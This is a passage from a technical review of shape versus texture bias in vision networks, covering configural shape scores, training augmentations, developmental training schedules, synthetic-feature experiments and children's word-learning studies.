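| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 2 | 2.8% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 4 | 5.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 12 | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 17 | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 44 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 56 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 56 | 77.8% |

The two ViT-B/16 models have similar ImageNet accuracy, 76.35 per cent for the one trained on labels and 74.96 per cent for the SigLIP model, but their Configural Shape Scores are 23.61 and 77.78 per cent. Two models can therefore match people's labels on about the same share of ordinary photographs and still differ greatly in how well they use the arrangement of parts.

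ResNet-50's score is low, but it has twelve complete pairs, and guessing would produce about one. This is evidence against the strongest version of the 2018 conclusion, that convolutional networks have no access to global shape.

With only 72 pairs, the five-pair gap between ResNet-50 and the supervised ViT could easily be due to chance. The researchers later repeated the test with 1,440 pairs. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, so the broad ranking is reliable.

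People took the same test. They saw each of the 144 pictures for 750 milliseconds, followed by half a second of visual noise, and then chose one of nine icons. Doshi and colleagues plot the human score as a line on a chart without stating the number, and report that the best models come close to it. They describe the experiment as small, so it gives only a rough idea of how people compare with the models.

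### Raising shape bias without raising this score

Training on stylised images, adversarial training, and sparse activation (which lets only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals) all greatly increase shape bias, but they hardly changed the Configural Shape Score. Stronger adversarial training raised shape bias further but left the score about the same. All three tests used convolutional networks. There was plenty of room for improvement, since ResNet-50 scored only 12 pairs out of 72.

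Across all 86 models, shape bias and the Configural Shape Score had a correlation of 0.64, so either score accounts for about 41 per cent (0.64 squared) of the variation in the other. The correlation doesn't mean that increasing a particular network's shape bias would increase its use of configural shape, because models trained on more varied data may do better on both tests.

Doshi and colleagues used a corrected form of shape bias that also takes account of how often a network gives the shape class:

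$\text{corrected shape bias} = \sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}} \times \sqrt{\frac{n_s}{n}}$

where $n$ is the total number of images. The ResNet-50 of Hermann and colleagues, with shape answers for 11.7 per cent of images and texture answers for 48.4 per cent, gets 0.15. If it stopped giving texture answers and gave no more shape answers, its ordinary shape bias would reach 100 per cent and its corrected score would reach 0.34. The correction makes the problem smaller, but losing texture can still more than double the score.

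Changing the test images can have a similar effect. In another set of conflict images, the texture appears only inside the object and the background is blank. The corrected shape bias rose substantially across the 86 models when they were tested on these images instead of the originals. For the architectures that also had a version trained on stylised images, the blank background raised the score about as much as stylised training did. The models had not changed, so the increase can't show that they had become better at processing shape.

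This supports Burgert and colleagues' objection that texture in the background gives the texture class extra evidence. A blank background probably also makes the outline easier to see, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the increase comes from weaker texture and how much from clearer shape.

The Configural Shape Score also predicted some other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with accuracy on noisy images was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For a test of whether models classify by the object or its background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32. The models differ in architecture, size and training data, so these results don't show that configural shape causes the other abilities. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison within a single architecture, as Gavrikov and Keuper did for shape bias.

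### Whether the joins give the answer away

Rearranging the squares also changes which strokes meet at their borders. Two strokes that join to form a wolf's ear in one picture might be far apart in the other, so a model could recognise the wolf from that join alone, without using the overall layout.

Doshi and colleagues argue against this using BagNets, which can't combine information from distant parts of an image. The BagNet with 33-pixel patches completed only 4 pairs, even though a patch that size is wide enough to include both sides of a join.

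The BagNet results show that very small details around the joins are not enough, but they don't rule out cues of intermediate size. Each square is 64 pixels wide, so a wolf's head might occupy two or four neighbouring squares. A model that recognised the head from those squares would score well even if it ignored the legs and body. It would still need to use the arrangement of several pieces, but not the shape of the whole animal. The published assessment of *Perceiving animacy in ‘identical’ images*, a study of attention and memory in people that used visual anagrams, raises a similar concern about configural cues of intermediate size.

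### Where the model combines the pieces

A vision transformer has a series of blocks, and in each block the image patches exchange information in a step called attention. Doshi and colleagues restricted this step to find out where DINOv2-B/14 combines distant parts of an image. The model divides the image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches, each 14 pixels wide and much smaller than the squares of the anagram.

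The researchers restricted one block at a time, in two ways. In the first, each patch could take in information only from patches one or two steps away, where a step is horizontal or vertical. In the second, it could take in information only from patches farther away. The class token, an extra set of numbers that gathers information from the whole image for the final answer, remained unrestricted. They then measured how much the class token changed and how many anagram pairs the model still got right.

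Limiting patches to their near neighbours greatly lowered the Configural Shape Score, mainly in the middle blocks. Removing the near neighbours had little or no effect. The supervised ViT-B/16, which has a much lower score to begin with, depended less on distant patches. Doshi and colleagues conclude that early blocks process patches locally, middle blocks reinterpret them using distant ones, and late blocks collect the results.

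However, the first restriction removes about 95 per cent of the patches and the second removes about 5 per cent. A patch in the middle of the image has 13 patches in its neighbourhood, counting itself and the 12 within two steps, and 243 outside it. Part of the difference may therefore come from how much information is removed rather than how far away it is. Letting each patch take in information from 13 patches chosen at random across the image would help to separate the effect of amount from that of distance.

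The connections called "distant" can also be short. Two steps cover 28 pixels, less than half the width of an anagram square, so many of these connections lie within a single square.

The evidence that the middle blocks matter most is stronger, because it comes from applying the same restriction at different depths. A further experiment on four sizes of DINOv2 removed long-range connections from all the blocks before or after a chosen point, and the class token again changed most around the middle. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) adds that models with high scores keep information about position into their deeper layers, where each patch's description already includes information from its surroundings.

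How a model represents position also seems to matter. The standard supervised ViT-B/16 learns a separate code for each position in the grid and completes 17 pairs. A version that uses rotary position embeddings, which represent the patches' relative positions, completes 37, or 51.4 per cent. A model trained on labels can therefore score above 50 per cent without captions or DINOv2's label-free method.

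ResNet-50 has no attention to restrict, so Doshi and colleagues compared the networks' internal responses to pairs of pictures. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, two pictures made from the same pieces produced similar responses even when one showed a wolf and the other an elephant. Just past the middle of the network, two wolves made from different pieces began to produce more similar responses than the wolf and the elephant did. By the last layers, sharing pieces made no difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made from the same pieces still produced the most similar responses in the last layer.

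### Painted animals from one generator

All the anagrams are black paintings on grey, which look unlike most ImageNet photographs, so models might score low because the style is unfamiliar. Doshi and colleagues reply that even low-scoring models can often classify one picture in a pair. This shows that the style doesn't prevent recognition altogether, but a model that ignores arrangement can get one picture right by giving the same answer to both. A model may also miss the second picture because it is a less convincing painting.

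All nine categories are animals, which may matter because in the 2018 tests VGG-19 used shape much more for man-made objects. A hammer or a chair is rigid and has distinctive parts, so models might score differently on anagrams of man-made objects.

The generator could also favour some models. It was trained on captioned pictures, as were several of the highest-scoring models. Their training data probably included more paintings than ImageNet does, and they may have learned to represent a painted wolf much as the generator does. SigLIP also classifies a picture by comparing it with written category names, while the supervised ViT uses its ImageNet classes. These differences could account for some of the gap between 17 and 56 pairs.

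They probably don't account for all of it. DINOv2 learned without captions and still completed 44 pairs, and the supervised model with rotary position embeddings completed 37. The larger test of 1,440 pairs doesn't address the concern, because it extends the same set of painted animals, so any advantage the generator gives a model would appear there too.

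## How cropping, blur and the order of training images change the preference

Training on repainted photographs made ResNet-50 classify images by shape. But the network's design could still make texture easier to learn, so that the network relies on shape only when texture no longer predicts the label.

### Whether shape is harder to learn

Hermann and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on images whose shape and texture conflict. They trained one copy of each network to classify the images by shape and another to classify them by texture, using between 5 and 100 per cent of the available training images. They then compared how much data and training each copy needed.

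The cleanest images showed large letters built from small ones, such as an H made of small Ss. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. The psychologist David Navon introduced these figures in the 1970s and found that people process the large letter faster. Both cues come from the same alphabet and differ only in size, so neither task is harder in principle. Pairing each of the 26 large letters with the 25 other letters, in five positions, gives 3,250 images. In the shape task, the test images used three small letters that never served as texture during training, so a network couldn't succeed by memorising combinations.

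Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet did so with less data and training. A BagNet limited to 17-pixel patches did better on the small letter, which suggests recognizing the large one requires information from a wider area. Networks also learned shape from the original conflict images and from damaged photographs, where the type of damage, such as fog, counted as texture. Hermann and colleagues are more cautious about these two sets because nobody knows how much of each cue can be recovered from the images.

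The letter test is good evidence that convolutional networks have no general difficulty with shape, but weaker evidence about photographs. Across photographs, an elephant's outline changes with its pose and the camera angle while its skin looks much the same, so shape could be harder to learn. Also, only one cue predicted the label in the test, whereas in ImageNet shape and texture usually both do.

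### Crops that cut away the outline

Networks trained on ImageNet are rarely shown a whole photograph. Each time an image is used in training, the standard procedure crops a random rectangle covering 8 to 100 per cent of its area, resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels and keeps the original label. The smallest square crop of a square photograph is 28 per cent as wide as the photograph. All areas in the range are equally likely, so about 46 per cent of crops cover less than half of the image and 18 per cent less than a quarter. A small crop of an elephant may show its wrinkled skin but none of its outline.

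The weighted rule for cats and elephants shows how this could favour texture. Suppose both weights start at zero and cropping removes the outline from 40 of every 100 images, making $s$ zero in those. Gradient descent changes a weight only when its input isn't zero, so all 100 images increase $w_t$ but only 60 increase $w_s$, and $w_t$ ends up at least $100/60 \approx 1.67$ times as large. With weights of 0.6 for shape and 1.0 for texture, the total for a cat with elephant skin is −0.4, and the classifier calls it an elephant.

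Hermann and colleagues compared random crops with crops that always come from the centre of the image.

| Network | Shape bias, random crops | Shape bias, centre crops | ImageNet accuracy, random crops | ImageNet accuracy, centre crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 56.4% | 50.7% |
| VGG-16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 71.8% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 76.6% | 70.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 80.3% | 77.3% |

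Centre crops increased the number of shape answers in all four networks. In ResNet-50, for example, shape answers rose from 11.7 to 16.3 per cent of the conflict images and texture answers fell from 48.4 to 41.1 per cent.

Centre crops also made the training images less varied, which probably explains the networks' lower accuracy. Inception-ResNet v2 gave more shape answers with centre crops at every stage of training, so for that network at least, the difference doesn't depend on when training stopped. In ResNet-50, raising the smallest allowed crop from 8 to 64 per cent of the image increased shape bias and reduced accuracy. Random cropping is therefore one cause of the texture preference, but every network in the table still prefers texture when trained on centre crops.

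### Colour, blur and noise

Most photographs in large collections show objects in good light, but people see the same objects in many different conditions. Hermann and colleagues therefore altered a random half of the training images. Each alteration on its own had at most a modest effect on ResNet-50. Blur raised its shape bias from 19.5 to 25.2 per cent, colour distortion to 25.8 and random noise to 30.7. Rotating images by quarter turns made no difference.

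The effects added up when the researchers combined the alterations. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it. "Stronger alterations" means applying each alteration to 75 per cent of images instead of 50, and "longer training" means 270 passes through the data instead of 90.

| Training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
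| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| + stronger alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| + longer training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

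Shape answers more than tripled, so the rise in shape preference doesn't come only from the loss of texture answers. About 60 per cent of images still received either a shape or a texture answer. Larger crops added 12.6 points, the most of any single change.

The first three changes raised shape bias to 36.1 per cent and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.7 points. The last three reduced accuracy by another 4.8 points. They also did little to improve results on sketches, where most of the improvement came from colour distortion.

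### Differences between architectures

Changing the architecture had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues trained 16 successful ImageNet architectures with the same settings and found that the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper found the opposite among ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training. The two results are compatible, since a better architecture may extract more shape information while the training that gives the highest ImageNet accuracy still favors texture.

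Three networks modelled on the primate visual system, the CORnets, had shape biases of 14.9, 20.3 and 36.7 per cent. The one that best matched measurements of brains and behaviour scored 20.3, about the same as an ordinary ResNet-50. A network that replaced convolution with attention between nearby positions scored 20.2 per cent, compared with 23.2 for a matched ResNet-50. So neither resembling the brain nor removing convolution is enough on its own to produce a human-like preference for shape.

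### Training images that follow a child's eyesight

Infants see poorly at first, so they begin learning about objects from images with little detail. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a similar sequence of images. They collected measurements of three human visual abilities from birth to age 25, fitted smooth curves to the data and used the curves to alter the training images.

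- Acuity is the ability to see fine detail. The program blurs each image, and the width of the blur is $\sigma = w/(750x)$, where $w$ is the image's width in pixels and $x$ is the acuity. At 20/600, a person has to stand 20 feet away to see what someone with standard vision sees from 600. An image 224 pixels wide then gets a blur of about 9 pixels. At 20/20 the blur is 0.3 pixels, which is hardly noticeable.
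- Contrast sensitivity is the ability to see faint differences in brightness. The program splits an image into wave patterns, from broad areas of light and dark to fine ripples, and deletes the weak ones.
- Colour vision develops from grey to full colour. The program mixes a greyscale copy with the original and gradually increases the share of colour.

For contrast, the program deletes every pattern whose strength is below

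$T_t = P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1 - C_t)\,/\,\max(t/\lambda,\,1)$

where $t$ is the simulated age in months, $P_{\max}$ is the strength of the strongest pattern in the image and $C_t$ is contrast sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1. The constants $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set the initial threshold and how fast it falls. With $\beta = 0.0001$ and a sensitivity of 0, patterns less than one ten-thousandth as strong as the strongest one disappear. When sensitivity reaches 1, the threshold is zero and the whole image remains.

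Training lasted 300 passes through the data. In the slowest version, each pass represented one month, so the simulated viewer reached age 25 at the end. Two faster versions used two and four months per pass, in some cases with different contrast settings. All tests used clear images.

The main experiments trained ResNet-50 on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. Ordinary training gave a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. The fastest version of the method raised these to 0.70 and 65.0 per cent. The middle version reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost 4.3 points of accuracy, and the slowest reached a shape bias of 0.90. On a smaller set of 280,000 photographs, the slowest version reached 0.94, close to the 0.96 that Lu and colleagues give for adults. The method also raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including vision transformers,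 and in networks trained on ImageNet.

These scores aren't exactly comparable with those of Hermann and colleagues, because Lu and colleagues take the median over the 16 shape categories instead of pooling all the images. They also chose their three versions from 48 combinations of settings, partly by looking at shape bias. They didn't tune the settings further for the larger collections, but they measured shape bias on the same conflict images, so the highest scores may be slightly too high.

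A test using 6,874 pictures supports the result. In each picture, a scene such as a medieval village is arranged to form a larger shape, such as a cat. A standard ResNet-50 identified the hidden shape in 8.7 per cent of the pictures, and one trained on stylised images did so in 14.3 per cent. A network trained on ImageNet with the slowest version of the new training reached 36.2 per cent. This is better evidence than the conflict images provide that the network uses overall shape, though it still missed almost two thirds of the hidden shapes.

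### Whether the order matters, and which ability matters most

Lu and colleagues tested whether the method works only because it adds many blurred, faint and grey images to the training, by applying the same alterations in random order. Averaged over three runs, the network that saw them in the order of development gave more shape answers and fewer texture answers than the random-order network in the middle and later parts of training.

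The comparison in the middle of training is hard to interpret because, by then, one network has been trained mostly on poor images and the other on a mixture. The difference late in training is more convincing because both networks have then been trained on nearly the same set of alterations. It suggests that starting with poor images has a lasting effect.

Li, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Learning More by Seeing Less*, also found an effect of training order. Training a small ResNet on line drawings and then on colour photographs moved its answers towards shape in the seven conflict categories they could test and raised its accuracy on photographs from 68.8 to 73.6 per cent.

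Lu and colleagues trained a network with each combination of developing acuity, colour and contrast sensitivity to find out which mattered most. Acuity alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, and acuity with colour raised it to 0.44. Contrast sensitivity alone raised it to 0.73, and all three together raised it to 0.85, so contrast sensitivity alone produced about three quarters of the full increase. Each combination was trained only once, but these gaps are much larger than the usual differences between repeated training runs of the same network.

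Earlier work on infant vision in networks had concentrated on blur, so the importance of contrast was unexpected. Lu and colleagues explain this importance by what each alteration removes. Blur removes fine patterns, whether strong or weak, while the contrast threshold removes weak patterns of any size. In their examples, the threshold leaves mostly the object's large structure. The small effect of acuity fits the results of Hermann and colleagues, where blur alone added less than six points.

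Strong shape bias appeared after about 20 simulated months, and Lu and colleagues compare this with children, who favour shape by about age two. The similar timing is weak evidence of a shared cause because the number of months per pass was an adjustable setting. Researchers also test children differently, usually by asking which other objects a new word applies to. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, found that even ordinary trained networks show a shape bias under conditions closer to those of the children's tests.

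Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) raise a more basic objection in *Feature blindness*: people may favour shape because of built-in constraints, while networks favour it only when their training images reward it. Lu and colleagues show that poor early vision is enough to produce a preference for shape in a network, but this does not establish whether it does so in children.

Other recent methods also raise shape bias without stylised images. Kihara, Yasuki and Taki's *The Shape of Events* (2026) trained an ordinary image network partly to imitate one that had learned from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so emphasise edges. The ordinary network's answers to conflict images moved towards those of people, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape when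 language guides the training.

### Labels that call for texture

The list of labels may also encourage networks to use texture. Many of ImageNet's dog breeds have similar outlines, so a network may need their coats to tell them apart. If the labels caused the preference, networks trained without them should favour shape more.

Hermann and colleagues tested several networks trained without labels. A ResNet-50 trained to tell how far an image had been rotated had a shape bias of 32.3 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent for one trained on labels. Another, trained with a method called SimCLR to match altered copies of the same photograph, reached 37.0 per cent. But a network trained on labels reached 40.4 per cent when its images were altered in the same ways, so the alterations probably mattered more than the absence of labels. A third label-free method, which also matched altered copies,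 scored only 14.4 per cent.

To get answers to the conflict images in this test, the researchers had to add a new classifier and train it on the 1,000 ImageNet labels, which reintroduced the dog breeds. They also used a second method that avoids this problem. For each image, it finds the five conflict images that produce the most similar internal responses and checks whether they share its shape or its texture. For the ResNet-50 trained on rotation, this gave a texture match for 42.7 per cent of images and a shape match for 3.3 per cent. Texture can therefore dominate a network's responses even if the network has never seen a label.

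Texture may still be more useful when labels are detailed, as with breeds of dog. *Robust Contrastive Learning Using Negative Samples with Diminished Semantics* (2021) describes networks trained to represent a photograph differently from a picture assembled from its patches. The assembled picture keeps the texture but loses the overall shape, so a stronger penalty for similar representations raised shape bias. At one setting, accuracy at naming the exact breed of dog fell from 72.9 to 67.6 per cent, while accuracy at recognising a dog hardly changed, from 97.8 to 97.7 per cent.

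Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026), in *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, found a similar drawback when they spread out the positions that a network's pooling steps compare, so that each step covered a wider area. Accuracy fell by 12.8 points on dog breeds but rose by 0.5 on silhouettes and 1.7 on traffic signs. The loss on dogs isn't clear evidence of a shift to shape, because they didn't use conflict images, and changing the pooling without retraining the filters may have damaged the network in other ways.

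These results show that texture helps with detailed labels, which explains why shape bias often lowers accuracy on ImageNet. Showing that the labels cause the preference would require changing only the labels. The ordinary ecoset network comes close to this test because its categories are everyday ones. Its shape bias of 0.34 is higher than the usual figure for ImageNet, but the photographs, crops and scoring also differed. The network still preferred texture, so removing fine distinctions between categories is probably not enough to reverse the preference.

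In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) changed only the labels. They used an existing network to sort the ImageNet photographs into between 2 and 64 broad groups, then trained new networks from scratch to predict those groups. With as few as eight groups, the new networks resembled activity in the higher visual areas of people and macaques at least as closely as a network trained on 1,000 classes did. They also came closer than the 1,000-class network to human judgements of which objects are alike.

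They didn't measure shape bias, and their results don't imply that it rose. The human judgements separate broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, and a network could tell many animals from vehicles by either outline or textures such as fur and metal. Because the networks were trained on the same photographs with the same settings, researchers could use them to test the label explanation directly. They could give each network a new final layer for the 16 categories and show it the conflict images.

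## Artificial categories defined by two attributes at once, for networks and for people

Nobody knows exactly how well shape and texture each predict the labels in a collection of photographs. If a network trained on ImageNet favours texture, the reason may be that texture predicts the labels slightly better. Artificial images remove this uncertainty because researchers can make both attributes predict every label perfectly and then see which one a network learns.

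### When either attribute would do

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated 100,000 images, each showing a single object with one of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. There were 100 images for each combination. Each object had a random position and a random tilt of up to 45 degrees. The images were 224 pixels wide, and the textures were patterns fine enough for a viewer to tell apart within a region 10 pixels wide.

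For the main test, they picked 4,900 training images in which two attributes always went together. In one set, for example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, while texture varied at random, so a network could find the right label from either shape or colour. In another set, shape went with texture and colour varied. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on each set and examined the results by decoding, which means training a simple classifier on a network's internal activations to see what information they contain:

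1. Freeze the trained network, show it images in which all three attributes vary independently, and record the activations in one of its upper layers.
2. Train a linear classifier to name one attribute, such as shape, from those activations alone.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new images.
4. Repeat the procedure with an untrained network, whose weights are still random, and compare.

The attributes have to vary independently in step 1. If every triangle were red, the classifier could identify the shape correctly from activations that contained only colour information.

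The untrained network is a useful baseline because even random filters pass on a good deal of information. Colour was the easiest attribute to decode from this network, followed by shape and then texture. When only one attribute predicted the label, training made that attribute easier to decode and the other two harder, though both could still be decoded above chance.

When two attributes both predicted the label perfectly, one always became much easier to decode than the other. In both architectures, colour was easier to decode than shape when the two were paired, and shape was easier than texture. Training sometimes even made the less decodable attribute harder to decode than it was in the untrained network, although that attribute predicted every label. In AlexNet this happened to shape in two of the upper layers when it was paired with colour, and to texture in one layer when it was paired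 with shape.

This result is evidence against the general claim that convolutional networks prefer texture. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both favour texture after training on ImageNet, but here they favoured shape, so architecture alone doesn't determine which attribute a network prefers. The result doesn't show which attribute they would prefer in photographs, because the outlines here changed only in position and tilt.

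In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen tested whether a network would rely on an easier feature even if it predicted the label less accurately. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One half of the list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, which depended on whether exactly one of two entries was 1. The hard feature matched the label in 90 per cent of examples. Even when the easy feature matched it in only 80 per cent, a five-layer network relied more on the easy one. The researchers measured this by testing the network on data in which only one of the features still predicted the label.

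The image experiments did not test reliance in this way, and decoding is an imperfect substitute. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs. The network reported both perfectly on new examples, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in its activations. A network can therefore use a feature that it represents weakly. The order of colour, shape and texture is good evidence about what the networks represented, but only indirect evidence about which attribute would determine their answers when the attributes conflict.

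### Why the stronger signal wins

In the weighted rule for cats and elephants, doubling the strength of the texture signal made texture count four times as much as shape. The same calculation for any strength shows why a small initial advantage can decide the outcome. Let shape enter as $s$ and texture as $a t$, where $a$ is the strength of the texture signal relative to the shape signal. In every training image $s$ and $t$ both equal the label $y$, which is +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. The classifier's total is

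$f = w_s s + w_t a t$

If $g$ is a positive number that depends on the size of the error and of the training step, then gradient descent changes the two weights by

$\Delta w_s = g \, y s = g$

$\Delta w_t = g \, y a t = a g$

The change in $w_t$ is always $a$ times the change in $w_s$. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the proportion $(1, a)$ throughout training, so we can write them as $c$ and $a c$ for some positive $c$. For a cat with elephant skin, $s$ is +1 and $t$ is −1, which gives

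$f = c - a(ac) = c(1 - a^2)$

The total is negative whenever $a$ is greater than 1, and the classifier then answers by texture.

| Strength of texture ($a$) | Total for an ordinary cat | Total for a cat with elephant skin | Answer to the conflict image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.64c | +0.36c | cat |
| 1.0 | 2.00c | 0 | undecided |
| 1.1 | 2.21c | −0.21c | elephant |
| 2.0 | 5.00c | −3.00c | elephant |

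A texture signal only 10 per cent stronger than the shape signal reverses the answer, even though both attributes predict the label equally well.

Starting with a preference for shape may not prevent this. If the weights start at $p$ for shape and $q$ for texture, the total for the conflict image is $p - aq + c(1 - a^2)$. The usual measure of error in classification keeps falling as the correct totals grow, so without a penalty on large weights, $c$ keeps growing. If $a$ is greater than 1, the last term eventually outweighs any initial preference for shape, though this could take a very long time.

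In a real network, the closest equivalent of $a$ may be how easily each attribute can be decoded before training, since Hermann and Lampinen's networks ended up with the same order of attributes as their untrained versions. Consistent with this, Hermann and Lampinen also cite a mathematical result by Saxe and colleagues showing that networks without nonlinear steps first learn the features that account for most of the variation in their inputs.

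The derivation explains why a network prefers one attribute, but not why it suppresses the other. In the two-weight rule, the shape signal stays in the input at full strength whatever weight it receives. A deep network also changes the filters that produce its signals, so it can lose information about shape as it gets better at detecting colour. The derivation also takes $a$ as given, so it doesn't explain why texture is the stronger signal in some images and the weaker one in others.

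### Weight updates that add up or cancel out

Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, examined whether the advantage comes from how training combines many images. They made four sets of simple images with two classes each. In one set, the first class contained horizontal rectangles in red or blue, and the second contained vertical rectangles in green or magenta. Another set replaced the colours with stripes that slanted forwards or backwards. The other two sets used the same colours and stripes on L and T shapes.

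VGG-19, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers were trained ten times on each set, then tested with one attribute missing or with the pairing reversed. The networks labelled nearly all the images correctly when only colour or texture was present, but with shape alone they got about half right, no better than guessing. When the pairing was reversed, almost all their answers followed colour or texture.

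This could mean that the networks couldn't learn these shapes, so Jarvers and Neumann also trained them on plain grey objects, which left shape as the only clue. A small convolutional network learned both shape tasks almost perfectly. VGG-19 reached 98.2 per cent on rectangles and 84 per cent on Ls and Ts, while ResNet-50 reached 75.5 per cent on rectangles and failed on the letters. Vision transformers learned neither task from scratch, but learned both after training on ImageNet. So the small convolutional network, at least, could learn the shapes but didn't when colour or texture was also available.

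To find out why, they compared how different images would change the network's weights. The neural tangent kernel measures this for a pair of images $x_i$ and $x_j$:

$\Theta(x_i, x_j) = \nabla_\theta f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_j)$

Here $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how much the output for image $x$ would change with each weight. The product is large when changing the same weights moves the outputs for both images in the same direction, so learning from one image also changes the output for the other.

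In small convolutional networks trained to use colour, images that produced similar updates formed groups, each mostly from a single class. This pattern was weaker in networks trained to use texture and almost absent in those trained to use shape. Training averages the updates from many images, so updates that agree add up and those that disagree partly cancel.

For example, a filter that responds slightly to red gets much the same update from every red rectangle. A filter that detects the edge between a rectangle and its background gets updates that vary with the colour of the rectangle and the brightness of the background. Suppose four images each change the colour filter's weight by +1 but change the edge filter's weight by +1, −1, +1 and 0. The average changes are 1 and 0.25, so the colour weight grows four times as fast. In the two-weight rule, this would have a similar effect to a stronger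 colour signal. Jarvers and Neumann's explanation therefore gives a possible reason for $a$ to exceed 1, which the derivation only assumes.

The groups came from networks that had already spent 30 passes through the data learning a single attribute, so they are weaker evidence of how colour learning begins than of how it continues. Jarvers and Neumann partly address this weakness by following networks from the start of training on both attributes. Those networks' updates resembled those of a colour or texture network more than those of a shape network.

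Jarvers and Neumann also built a convolutional network in which nearby positions compete, so that fewer units respond to each image and the updates overlap less. After training on coloured rectangles, this network labelled 86.5 per cent of plain grey ones correctly and followed shape in 68.6 per cent of conflicts between shape and colour. With striped rectangles, it followed shape in only 34.4 per cent of conflicts. It was also slightly less accurate than the ordinary network on the training task, and they infer that competition makes colour and texture harder to learn without making shape easier.

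Networks favoured texture over shape in these experiments but did the opposite in Hermann and Lampinen's, probably because the images differed. A horizontal and a vertical rectangle have the same corners and straight edges, so only their proportions distinguish them, whereas a triangle can be recognised from one corner. A single filter can also easily detect the direction of broad stripes. Networks favoured colour over shape in both sets of experiments, even though Jarvers and Neumann chose colour classes that a simple linear rule can't separate.

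### Striped squares and dotted circles

*CNNs Don’t See Shape* (Kayyam, 2026) attributes the preference to the design of convolutional networks. The argument is based partly on the experiment in the *Position* paper. That experiment uses 5,000 training images of striped squares and dotted circles, which vary in size and position within an image 28 pixels wide. Either the outline or the pattern is enough to identify the class.

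Kayyam tested a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a network without convolution on four kinds of image, with ten training runs for each. All the models were almost perfectly accurate when shape and texture agreed. When the pairing was reversed, their answers followed texture, so accuracy measured by shape collapsed. The models also did better on images with only texture than on images with only shape, so texture ranked above shape in both the conflict test and the removal test.

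A fourth model, a convolutional network that lets fewer of its units respond at once, gave more shape answers. Kayyam takes this to show that changing the architecture can change the preference. But the network showed no improvement when the objects were textured digits or clothing.

The agreement between the two kinds of test is useful because the dispute over ImageNet networks is partly about whether such tests can be compared. The conclusion about architecture is less convincing. Jarvers and Neumann found that a network without convolution also follows colour and texture, so convolution can't be the whole cause, and Hermann and Lampinen found ordinary convolutional networks that favoured shape. Kayyam's images also give texture an advantage, because any small patch from inside the object identifies the class by its pattern, while only patches at the edge show any of the outline.

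### How children extend a new word

People face a similar problem when they learn a word from one example. In 1988, the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones studied how young children solve it. Scientific American's *For Word Learning, Size Matters If You’re A Dog* describes the procedure. A researcher showed a three-year-old a blue, wooden, U-shaped toy about two inches across and said, "This is a dax." The researcher then brought out seven other toys. Some had the same shape but a different size, some were made of cloth or sponge, and some had the same size and texture but a different shape. The researcher either asked whether each toy was a dax or held up two and asked which one was.

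The children mostly applied the word to objects of the same shape, even when the texture or size differed, according to a Macmillan textbook figure adapted from the study. Psychologists call this the shape bias, but it is a different measure from the score from the conflict images.

Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, gave a version of this test to Inception, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each trial used three photographs: a new object, one with the same shape in a different colour, and one with the same colour but a different shape. They recorded the network's internal response to each photograph and counted the match with the response closer to the new object's as the network's choice.

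The network chose the shape match in 68 per cent of 50 trials with photographs from a psychology laboratory, and in 97 per cent of 30 trials with web photographs on white backgrounds. This result came a year before the texture result of Geirhos and colleagues, and the two are compatible because Ritter and colleagues tested shape against colour, not texture. It is also compatible with the later finding that networks favoured colour over shape in artificial images. ImageNet contains cars of every colour, so colour predicts its labels less well than it did in those images.

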